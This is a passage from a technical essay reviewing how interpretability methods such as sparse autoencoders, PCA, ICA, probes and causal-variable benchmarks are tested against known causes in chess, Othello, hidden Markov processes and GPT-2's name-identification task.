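The SAEs found something that the models had learned, because the same method recovered almost nothing from random weights. But they also lost information, since the probes could read the board almost perfectly from the same activations. How much they lost on chess is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper lists the best SAE scores for chess pieces as 0.41 and 0.67 instead of 0.48 and 0.85.

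Coverage gives partial credit, so a score of about 0.5 doesn't mean half of the properties have their own latent. In an earlier report, Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello model (cited in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*).

Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs with 8,192 latents did better than those with 4,096 when scored against the known boards. The larger SAEs looked no better on the usual measures, which were sparsity and how well the model still predicted moves from reconstructed activations.

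The comparison with random weights matters most for individual properties. An SAE on the random chess model scored 0.95 on reconstructing whether the player to move still has a queen, against 0.97 for the trained model. Queens tend to disappear as the game goes on, so position in the text largely predicts whether the player still has one. On whether the player to move is in check, the SAE scored 0.00 for the random model and 1.00 for the trained model.

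Coverage can also be high because a property is common. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.52 for a property that holds in 35% of positions. The best latent for "can give check" scored 0.54 in the trained model, which would look like partial success if the best latent in the random model had not scored 0.52.

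For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces still on their starting squares. An SAE trained after the first layer, where the model has computed little of the board state, scored 0.01 on reconstruction without these pieces and 0.52 with them.

Labelled probes did much worse on some strategic properties, with an F1 of 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks. The low SAE coverage of pins (0.33) and forks (0.38) therefore can't be attributed to the SAEs alone, because the model may not represent these properties along a direction.

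### "My piece" and "white piece"

The scores also depend on how the experimenter labels the pieces. Early work on Othello found that a linear probe could not read the board well when the discs were labeled black and white, but could when they were labeled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

The difference comes from a product. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc belongs to the player to move when m = c·p is +1. Since p² = 1, the colour is

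c = m·p

If the network has one direction for m and another for p, no weighted sum of the two gives c. The sum digit of the microprocessor's adder presents the same problem. An experimenter who listed only "black" and "white" as causes would find few matching components and might wrongly conclude that the decomposition had failed or that the network did not represent the board.

A probe for black and white still does better than guessing, which could hide the mistake. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how accurate a linear decoder can be if it knows only where the players placed their discs and ignores all flips. It gets about 76% of squares right when they are labelled black, white or empty, and 80% when they are labelled mine, theirs or empty. These placements explain the success of a black-and-white probe on the network, whereas a probe for mine and theirs recovers a board that requires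 working out the flips.

Karvonen and colleagues labelled Othello pieces as "mine" and "yours". For chess, they recorded activations only just before White's move, when "my knight" and "the white knight" mean the same thing. This avoids a problem illustrated by one of their latents, which activates for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. If the latent were scored against labels based on colour, it would seem to merge two unrelated causes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it has a single meaning, an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

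Cao and colleagues used rule violations, rather than pieces, as the known causes in an Othello model: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to enclose any opposing discs, and moving out of turn. Probes trained with labels could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three violations. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels, based on how far the activation moves from one turn to the next. It responds when these distances become unusually short after a move, compared with those in legal games.

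This detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. When Cao and colleagues measured distances between SAE latent values instead, the best of eight SAE designs raised this to about 75%. However, choosing that design required labels, and only some of the eight improved on the raw activations. The SAEs therefore carry some information about broken rules, but the result doesn't identify a latent for any rule.

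### Beliefs about a hidden state

Chess moves determine the board completely, so a perfect predictor is never uncertain about it. In other processes, the data leave the state uncertain. A *hidden Markov model* has a few hidden states and moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step it emits a token, and an observer sees only the tokens.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, argue that a network trained to predict such tokens should represent a *belief state*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. If η is the row of current probabilities, the observer who sees token x updates it to

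η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer has different beliefs about the position in the cycle. The digit after next is certain to be 0 in the "01" case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the "10" case. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose information required to predict the one after it.

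The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each matched to one of the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's matching token with probability 0.85, or either of the other two with probability 0.075 each. After a single A, the ideal beliefs about the current state are 85% for the state matched to A and 7.5% for each of the others. If a B follows, they become about 36%, 59% and 5% for the states matched to A, B and C.

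Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 units per layer on Mess3 sequences. They then looked for the linear map from activations a to beliefs b that minimises

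Σ ‖b_i − (W·a_i + c)‖²

The map projected the activations onto a plane, and the fractal appeared there in detail.

A flexible regression might produce such a picture from almost any data, so they ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, the error was nearly the same. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

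For another process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit indicating whether they differ, the full geometry appeared only in the joined activations of all layers, not in any single layer. Distances between represented beliefs correlated much better with the true distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with differences in next-token prediction (R² = 0.31). Any decomposition of a single layer would have missed part of the state for this process.

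A regression can recover the beliefs from a network's activations even if training didn't put them there. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. A regression on the activations predicted the ideal beliefs well, with an R² of 0.93 when the tokens were most informative. But it did hardly any better than the same regression on an untrained network, and a regression on the last four tokens alone did as well or better. In such a process, recent tokens nearly determine the beliefs, and even an untrained network's activations preserve information about those tokens. Shai and colleagues' shuffled control can't detect this, though the fall in error during training is evidence that their network learned to do more than preserve recent tokens.

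They didn't test whether the network uses the directions they found, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out. It recommends Mess3 for such tests because the correct prediction after an intervention can be computed for any belief.

### What PCA and SAEs make of a triangle

If the belief plane accounts for most of the variance, PCA will find it without the labels used in the regression. But Mess3's three states are symmetric, so the axes within the plane are arbitrary.

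The mean correlation coefficient would not show this. The directions for the three probabilities are 120 degrees apart, and two perpendicular axes can match any two of them. The score lies between 0.93 and 0.97 for any rotation of the axes, even though the axes correspond to hidden states only by accident.

The beliefs are a problem for an SAE because they aren't sparse. An observer of Mess3 always assigns some probability to all three states. The easiest sparse description of a filled triangle is a set of latents that each cover one region of it, as the latents for the character count covered stretches of a line. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) found this kind of tiling. For example, one latent was active near one corner of the triangle and another along the opposite side.

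Abdullah X tried a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which gave no improvement either. He grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means and estimated how often the network moved from one cluster to another. With informative tokens, the estimates came close to the true transition probabilities, but they were about as close for an untrained network. With moderately informative tokens, training made a clear difference. Replacing the activations with SAE latent values left the result almost unchanged for informative tokens and made it worse for moderately informative ones.

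### Five processes in one token

Real data have many causes at once, so Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were "Bloch walks", a related kind of process whose state is a vector of three numbers. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, which gave no sign that the token combined several outputs.

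A network could represent its beliefs about the five processes as a probability for every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or as separate probabilities for each process, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Both representations contain the same information because the processes are independent, so the probability of any combination is the product of the probabilities of its individual states.

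PCA distinguishes these possibilities well. Before training, it took about 100 components to explain 95% of the variance. After training, it took 11, close to the 10 expected if the model represents the beliefs separately and far from the 135 expected if it represents them jointly. Unlike the six components of the character count, this number is informative, because the researchers had calculated in advance how many components to expect under each hypothesis.

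The principal components don't separate the processes. Levinson trained a similar network on five such processes and plotted its principal components. Each process was clearest in a different set of components, such as the third and fourth for one of the Bloch walks, but each of these plots also clearly sorted the inputs by at least one other process.

Shai and colleagues found the separate planes by holding four of the five processes fixed, varying the other, and applying PCA to the resulting activations. Repeating this for each process gave five roughly two-dimensional subspaces, nearly perpendicular to one another. This is a factorial design used to find components as well as to test them, and it requires knowing the processes. Shai and colleagues conclude that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

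Levinson's method trains an SAE, groups latents whose directions lie in a common low-dimensional subspace, and fits a triangle or similar shape to each group. Five of six groups each matched a different process, and the sixth was noise. Linear regressions from a group to the beliefs about its process had R² values from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.61. These results are for the best of many settings, and that setting seems to have been chosen using the true beliefs, although Levinson describes the recovery as unsupervised. The results still suggest that a group of latents can track a cause that no single latent tracks.

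Levinson then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the true states. In five of 13 promising groups, position in the fitted shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did, in at least one of two tests. This was not true of any of the three groups of randomly chosen latents. But steering the model along the shapes worked about as well for some random groups as for most of the real ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because there are no known beliefs to compare the shapes with.

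### When the list of causes is wrong

The experimenter knows the hidden state of the program that generates the data, but a network that sees only the tokens can't reliably infer it. In the easiest of the four-state processes, even an ideal observer identifies the current state correctly just 56% of the time. The k-means clusters agreed with the true state in 49% of cases, which is fairly close to that maximum, and a labelled probe agreed in 55%.

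When the tokens carried very little information about the state, the clusters no longer corresponded to the hidden states. Abdullah X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen cluster and checked whether the network's prediction moved towards the prediction for the corresponding state. With informative tokens, the right cluster brought it much closer and a wrong one pushed it further away. With uninformative tokens, the two had almost the same effect, because separate regions for the process's four states were no longer useful for prediction.

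The hidden states aren't unique because, as Shai and colleagues note in their 2024 paper, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. The experimenter's version can't be identified from the data alone. Shai and colleagues therefore define the geometry by what each context implies about the future, which is the same for all of these models.

Even in a game, the board may not be the right cause to check against. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games instead of random ones. After one opening, the model predicted a move that it rejected after another opening that led to the same board. An SAE that represented this model faithfully would have to distinguish the two openings, and would score lower for doing so if the list of known causes contained only the board.

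The right list can also change during training. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, beliefs about the five processes became correlated, and separate beliefs no longer contained all the useful information. Early in training, the network still compressed its activations to about ten dimensions. With enough noise, it later expanded them and predicted better. A list of the five separate beliefs would therefore suit the early network but be incomplete for the later one.

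An experimenter can therefore excuse a poor score by saying that another list might have done better. But trying lists until one fits would make the check worthless. It is safer to derive the competing lists before looking at the components, as in the comparison of 10 dimensions with 242, and to score them all on the same activations.

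## Names and positions in a sentence task

The board games and random processes had a hidden state that researchers could compute for every input. Ordinary text has no such state, but a narrow type of sentence has something similar. In the *indirect object identification* task, a language model has to continue "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". The experimenter chooses both names and their order. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this task to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 Small. They first isolated each cause with simple averages computed from labels. The best SAEs controlled the model almost as well as these averages did, but only when they were trained on sentences from the task.

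### How GPT-2 picks the name

Each sentence has three known causes: the indirect object (the name that occurs once, here John), the subject (the repeated name, here Mary) and the order in which the two first appear.

Wang and colleagues (2022) had already traced how GPT-2 Small solves the task. Some attention heads detect that a name is repeated. Others send the last word two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it stands. These signals steer a third group of heads, the *name movers*, away from the repeated name, so they copy the other name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore had evidence that the model uses the causes they chose, whereas most researchers who label a chess board or a text have to assume this.

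The measure of performance was the logit difference, which is the indirect object's log-probability minus the subject's. It averaged about 3.3, so the model typically gave the right name about 27 times the probability of the wrong one. This measure also detects the effects of interventions too weak to change the model's top prediction.

### A dictionary built from averages

The supervised dictionary has one vector for every name in each role and one for each order. The vector for John as the indirect object is

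u(IO = John) = average activation when the indirect object is John − average activation over all sentences

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three vectors:

x ≈ average + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(order)

Each vector is either present at full strength or absent, whereas an SAE latent can take any positive value.

Simple averages work here because the experimenters chose names and order independently. If John usually came first, the average for John would also contain part of the vector for that order. In the study's 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by regression for such data. They also prove that if a linear method can't detect an attribute in the activations, the attribute's vectors shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

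To change the indirect object from John to Mike, one swaps the two vectors:

new activation = old activation − u(IO = John) + u(IO = Mike)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of three units has an overall average activation of (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), an average of (2.6, 1.0, 0.3) for John and an average of (1.7, 1.4, 0.5) for Mike. Subtracting the overall average from each name's average gives the vectors (0.6, 0, −0.2) for John and (−0.3, 0.4, 0) for Mike. Subtracting John's vector from an activation of (2.9, 0.7, 0.1) and adding Mike's gives (2.0, 1.1, 0.3). The overall average cancels, so this is the same as subtracting John's average and adding Mike's, which is the operation that moved the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

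To get a standard for judging edits, the researchers ran the model on the sentence with Mike in John's place, copied the resulting activation into the original run and recorded the predicted name. An edit succeeded if it led to the same prediction. They edited a whole group of heads at a time because a single head has little effect on its own.

In the preprint, the supervised edits agreed with the true replacement more than 80% of the time for every attribute and group of heads. This is a weak test for the subject. The right answer is John whoever the subject is, so leaving the activation unchanged often gives the same prediction.

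### Sparse autoencoders on the same task

Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on sentences from the task and others on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They compared both kinds with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

The first comparison tested approximation by replacing activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much of the logit difference survived. A reverse test removed the reconstruction, keeping only the average and the reconstruction error, to see whether the error still contained anything useful. The SAEs trained on the task did well on both tests, and those trained on web text did not.

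The second comparison tested control. An SAE might represent John with several latents that are active in different contexts, so the test could not require one latent per name. For each edit, a search procedure removed some latents active in the original activation and added some active in the target activation, choosing those that brought the result closest to the target. When limited to two latents, it could swap one for another, much as the supervised edit does.

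An SAE could do well on this test without separating the causes. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order (about 100,000 here), swapping one latent would replace the entire activation. So the researchers also measured what share of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The original type of SAE, which uses an L1 penalty, did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer types, Gated and TopK, were competitive with it, especially TopK. The published version revises the preprint's conclusion that SAEs fall short of supervised features, which was based on tests of only the original type.

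The TopK result benefited somewhat from the experimenters' knowledge. They allowed three active latents per activation, the same number as in the supervised dictionary, and no such guide exists for choosing this number on ordinary text.

With SAEs trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits discarded almost the whole activation. The null control was a set of SAEs trained on the task with decoder directions fixed at random values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the web-text SAEs, so for this task, learning directions from general text was no more useful than training on task sentences with random directions.

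The web-text SAEs were of the original type. A newer type might have done better, but a smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that it would not have been enough. The experiment used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Each prompt described a child who loved one kind of animal and one sport, and ended with "So [name] really loved both". When the researchers copied in the activation from a prompt with a different animal, the model ranked the new animal above the five others 77% of the time. With the supervised edit, it did so 73% of the time. TopK SAEs trained on the stories did not reproduce the full effect, even when the search changed eight latents.

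By contrast, SAEs of the original type did well on another task when trained on it. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping two latents gave the same prediction as the true replacement 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. Across these experiments, the training data seem to matter at least as much as the type of SAE.

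The third comparison tested interpretability. The researchers compared the sentences that activated a latent with those that had a particular name, order or combination of the two. They also allowed sets of up to ten names. Many latents had an F1 score above 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. Swapping only the latents that best matched a name did not work much worse than the free search, so for task SAEs the labels agreed reasonably well with the latents' effects. However, a few hundred names can form an enormous number of sets of ten, which makes it easier to find a good match by chance. Makelov and colleagues call this part exploratory.

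### Hidden subject names and a split order

Two specific failures, both in one name mover head, are not visible in the average scores. The head's queries, the vectors that determine where it attends, contain both names. The two names matter about equally to the output, since removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

The SAEs nonetheless found far more of the indirect-object names than the subject names, an imbalance the researchers call *feature occlusion*. With 8,192 latents and the most successful penalty, 85% of the indirect-object names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5, but only 10% of the subject names did. No combination of the four dictionary sizes and four penalties they tried found more than 10% of the subject names.

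The vectors for the subject names were slightly shorter than those for the indirect objects. To test whether this was why the SAEs missed some subject names, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. The more they subtracted, the more subject names the SAEs found. Artificial activations built from vectors with the same lengths but random directions showed a similar pattern.

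The L1 penalty explains how a small difference in length can have a large effect. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length m and a latent along that direction has the value z. The loss is (m − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = m − λ/2. Compared with leaving the feature out, the latent lowers the loss by

m² − (λm − λ²/4) = (m − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, capturing a feature of length 1 lowers the SAE's loss by 0.25, while capturing one of length 0.8 lowers it by only 0.09, which is 64% less. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs found even fewer subject names with smaller penalties.

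An analyst relying on the SAE would conclude that this head ignores the subject's name, much as the top principal components hid the hard feature in the two-feature network.

In the other failure, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning in them. This differs from feature absorption because no second feature is involved.

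Overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting, since SAEs trained from other random seeds or on other sentences found similar latents more often than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with points scattered at random around two centres. A person would want an SAE with one latent for each centre, but a suitably randomised SAE with many latents has a lower training loss, even with unlimited data. The extra latents presumably help because some of them point towards the random scatter around each centre. A score based on the best single latent would be low for the order, even though the latents together identify it.

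### Causal variables and counterfactual pairs

Makelov and colleagues chose the latents separately for each edit, using the target activation. A stricter test is to choose one set of components for each cause and use it on every input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) apply this test to several language models and tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

Each task comes with a simple algorithm that the model might follow. The algorithm's intermediate quantities are called *causal variables*. In two-digit addition, one of them is the carried digit. For example, the base input might be 17 + 25, which carries a 1, and the *counterfactual* input might be 30 + 47, which carries nothing. If the algorithm computes 17 + 25 but takes the carried digit from 30 + 47, it returns 32 instead of 42.

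The researchers then do the same to the language model. They run it on 17 + 25 but replace the values of the components that supposedly hold the carried digit with those from the run on 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the components pass the test for this pair. The score is the percentage of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree, counting only inputs that the model answers correctly without intervention.

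Well-chosen pairs of inputs can distinguish variables that normally go together. In a multiple-choice question, the model might work out where the right answer is in the list and then look up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question, with the letter D, and first in the counterfactual, with the letter Q. Copying the position from the counterfactual into the base run should make the model answer A, the first letter in the base list, while copying the answer letter should make it answer Q.

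A third task uses facts about cities from the RAVEL benchmark. The variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the variable being changed, and the other half ask about a different variable, which should stay the same. Replacing the entire activation changes all the facts at once, so it should fail on about half of the prompts.

### Selecting components with a mask

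A decomposition doesn't indicate which of its components hold the carried digit. MIB finds them with a learned mask, a list with an entry m_j of 0 or 1 for each component:

new value of component j = (1 − m_j)·(value on the base input) + m_j·(value on the counterfactual input)

Training adjusts the mask so that the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible on labelled pairs. The researchers applied masks to principal components, to the latents of public SAEs and to plain neurons, meaning the individual numbers in the activation. For comparison, they used *distributed alignment search*, which uses the labels to learn perpendicular directions for the variable in question, rather than starting from a given set of components.

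The mask also uses labels, so a decomposition can pass the test if some set of its components isolates a cause, even if no single component does. The ten latents for the order of the names could pass together, as could the sine and cosine components of a circle. A decomposition that merges causes would still fail. In the earlier example with two causes 60 degrees apart, each principal component depends equally on both causes. Taking one component from the counterfactual partly changes both causes, and taking two changes both completely.

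Passing doesn't make the components readable either. A mask over neurons may select hundreds of them, each of which also responds to other things.

### Results by task

These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, at the best layer for each method:

| Causal variable | Supervised directions | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, questions about colours | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
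| Answer position, science questions | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| Carried digit | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

The supervised directions score highest in every row, as expected, because the labels determine both the directions and the choice among them. More surprisingly, neither PCA nor SAEs clearly improve on plain neurons. For the position of the answer, the selected SAE latents score lower than replacing the whole activation.

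Scores averaged over all layers are less favourable to PCA on the questions about colours, where it scores 53% and neurons score 66%. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the data set, with only about 100 examples, is too small. If each example supplies one activation, PCA can find at most 99 directions with any variance in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

Every method did poorly on the carried digit, and on Gemma-2-2B, which splits numbers into single digits, the results were at chance. The supervised directions failed too, so the low scores are weak evidence against PCA or SAEs. The models may add numbers without a carried digit, as Llama appeared to do in the questions about months, or they may represent the carried digit in a way that no set of directions captures.

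MIB also includes the task with two names, on GPT-2 Small. The causal variables are the subject's identity and position, in the four heads that steer the name movers away from the subject. The score is the mean squared error in predicting the logit difference, so lower is better:

| Method | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
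| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The whole-head result comes from assigning three heads to position and one to identity. Much of the separation therefore already exists between heads, and selecting parts of heads improves it somewhat. An error of 2.2 still means a typical miss of about 1.5, which is large next to the average logit difference of 3.3 that Makelov and colleagues measured on similar sentences. The algorithm evidently describes these heads only roughly.

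SAEs are missing from this table, so MIB doesn't directly contradict the good results for TopK. The two studies also differ in training data. MIB used general-purpose SAEs but computed the principal components from the task's own examples. SAEs trained on each task might have scored higher. But people use SAEs largely because one dictionary is supposed to serve many tasks, and the comparison is fair for that purpose.

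Mueller and colleagues note that their result agrees with AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering models towards a chosen concept, on which SAEs did poorly against simple baselines. Steering a model is a different task from isolating a variable, so the agreement makes it less likely that something peculiar to MIB's masks caused the SAEs' poor results.

### Independent components

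PCA has long been used on language networks. Barez and colleagues recount that Elman applied it in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. ICA has been used much less on modern language models, and MIB's comparison did not include it. According to *ICA Lens* (2026), ICA lacked, among other things, reliable ways to fit it, tools for browsing the components, and tests on specific tasks. The paper provides a more stable fitting procedure and a broader set of evaluations, and presents ICA as a way to interpret models without training another dictionary.

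ICA, which doesn't need perpendicular directions, might do better than PCA on some of these tasks. The order of the names is independent of the names themselves and has two values, so it satisfies ICA's assumptions.

Names are harder for ICA to separate than positions. The roughly 100,000 combinations of two names and an order imply a few hundred names. A single GPT-2 head works in 64 dimensions, so classical ICA would return at most 64 components there, too few for one per name. SAEs do not have this limit, and the task SAEs found separate latents for most indirect-object names. Showing that ICA matches SAEs in general would therefore require testing it on causes like these, as well as scoring how readable its components look. Running ICA with MIB's masks would allow a direct comparison with PCA, SAEs and neurons.

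### Regions instead of directions

PCA, ICA and SAEs all describe every activation with the same set of directions. In Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, the directions depend on where the activation lies. The method, a *mixture of factor analyzers*, divides the space of activations into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. An activation in region k is approximately

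x ≈ μ_k + W_k·z

where μ_k is the centre, the columns of W_k are the local directions, and z gives the position along them. Training finds the regions and directions together, without labels, by making the observed activations as probable as possible. If an activation lies between regions, the method weights them by how probable each is.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each. One region in Llama covers film and story genres, and its local directions separate fantasy from television series and detective stories. Another centres on the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, historic registers and political bodies.

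Rotating the local directions within a region doesn't change the model's fit, so the local subspace is the meaningful unit, as it was for the beliefs about each hidden process. Many small flat regions could also approximate a curve, such as the one that represents the character count.

On MIB's facts about cities, the mixture did better than PCA and SAEs. For Llama, it scored 82% on continents, 63% on countries and 67% on languages, 5 to 11 points higher than either method. On continents, it scored slightly higher than the supervised directions in both models. But on the position of the answer in multiple-choice questions, it scored 71% for Llama, below PCA and far below the supervised directions.

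In a follow-up on Gemma, restricting the mask to region centres hardly changed the scores for cities but lowered the score for answer positions from 80% to 39%. The region an activation occupies apparently reflects a city's continent, country and language, whereas the answer position also depends on the local directions.

The comparison with SAEs has the same weakness as MIB's own, because Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture for this test on MIB's training examples. The comparison with PCA is fairer in this respect. Shafran and colleagues measured the mixture's scores on the data MIB provides for tuning and copied the other methods' scores from MIB, so differences of a point or two mean little. The mixture's lead over PCA on cities is too large to dismiss on these grounds, though it comes from a single data set.

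Two further results in favour of the mixture are less convincing. Human and automated judges considered 96% of its decomposition interpretable, weighted by size, compared with 29% for SAEs. But the mixture has only two parts to judge, the centre and the local offset. The offset counted as interpretable if an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant activations lacked, whereas an SAE latent counted only if its existing description fitted the context. These are different tests, and the SAEs' low score may partly reflect poor descriptions.

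The other result concerns steering. Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a region's centre and had a language model rate whether the resulting text was fluent and expressed the intended concept. Using AxBench's rating scheme, the median score was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one layer. However, each method steered towards the concepts it had found itself, and some concepts are easier to express than others. Moving towards a centre also replaces part of the original activation:

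new activation = (1 − α)·(old activation) + α·μ_k

At α = 1, nothing of the original remains. Makelov and colleagues measured the size of their edits to detect this kind of overwriting, but overwriting doesn't necessarily lower a rating of fluency and concept, because the steered text can mention the right concept even if the model has lost the names, their order and everything else in the sentence.

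## Recovering causes in theory and in a light tunnel

Several of the decompositions so far had more than one equally good answer. For example, any pair of perpendicular axes fits a circle equally well in PCA. Causes are *identifiable* if the data and the method's assumptions leave only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering or rescaling. Observing a system is generally not enough to identify its causes, but varying a few of them at a time can be. Researchers have proved this under precise conditions. But when they tried methods that rely on such variation on a real optical device with five known causes, none recovered the causes consistently.

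### Rotating Gaussian causes

Suppose two independent Gaussian causes a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, act along directions u and v, so that x = a·u + b·v. The probability density of a pair of values is

p(a, b) = (1/2π)·exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

This depends only on the distance of the point (a, b) from the origin, so a plot of many such points is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by an angle θ:

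a′ = a·cos θ + b·sin θ

b′ = b·cos θ − a·sin θ

Rotation leaves all distances from the origin unchanged, so a′ and b′ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. The activation in terms of these new causes is

x = a′·(u·cos θ + v·sin θ) + b′·(v·cos θ − u·sin θ)

The same activations could therefore have come from two other causes acting along two other directions. Every angle gives another such explanation, and all of them predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data doesn't help distinguish them.

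ICA could separate the coin flips in the earlier 60-degree example because rotating them makes the resulting values dependent. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees gives a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2. Only b′ is zero when the coins agree, and only a′ is zero when they differ.

The same reasoning gives ICA something to search for. For a variable z with mean 0 and variance 1, the *excess kurtosis*, the average of z⁴ minus 3, is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a coin flip. If two independent causes both have excess kurtosis κ, their mixture a·cos θ + b·sin θ has

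κ·(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

Suppose two independent causes with equal variance and the same nonzero excess kurtosis are mixed with weights cos θ and sin θ. The mixture's excess kurtosis is furthest from zero when θ is 0 or 90 degrees, where the mixture is just one of the causes, and half as large at 45 degrees. Mixing makes the values more Gaussian, so ICA can look for the least Gaussian directions. Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA recovers independent causes up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

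### Why nonlinear mixing removes the guarantee

The guarantee disappears if the causes can combine nonlinearly, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed for ICA in 1999. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result about disentangled representations, which have one variable per cause, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If two or more independent causes have a continuous distribution, infinitely many other sets of causes have the same distribution and could have produced the same data. Each cause in these other sets depends on every original cause.

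Their proof uses the rotation of Gaussians again:

1. Replace each cause by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values so that each new value mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1.

For example, two causes that are already spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have values 0.9 and 0.5. Converting these to Gaussian values gives 1.28 and 0, rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives alternative causes with values 0.82 and 0.18. If the first original cause alone drops to 0.5, both alternative causes change to 0.5. But the alternative causes are also independent and evenly spread, so nothing in the data distinguishes them from the originals. A representation with one variable for each original cause must mix the alternative ones, and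 vice versa.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data, which would be enough for some simple supervised methods to learn the best possible answer.

The theorem is consistent with the result for linear ICA because a system that mixes the original causes linearly mixes the alternative ones nonlinearly, so a method that allows only linear mixing excludes the alternatives. Any guarantee that PCA, ICA or a sparse autoencoder recovers the causes therefore depends on the network adding them along fixed directions. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't represent the character count that way.

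Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the causes can be recovered in practice. A method may happen to favor the original causes over the alternatives, and real data may have structure that helps. Such a tendency in a method is called an *inductive bias*, and it has to suit the data. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no causes, which have no continuous distribution. For these, the earlier proof about the consistency loss leads to a similar conclusion.

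### An experiment with 12,600 models

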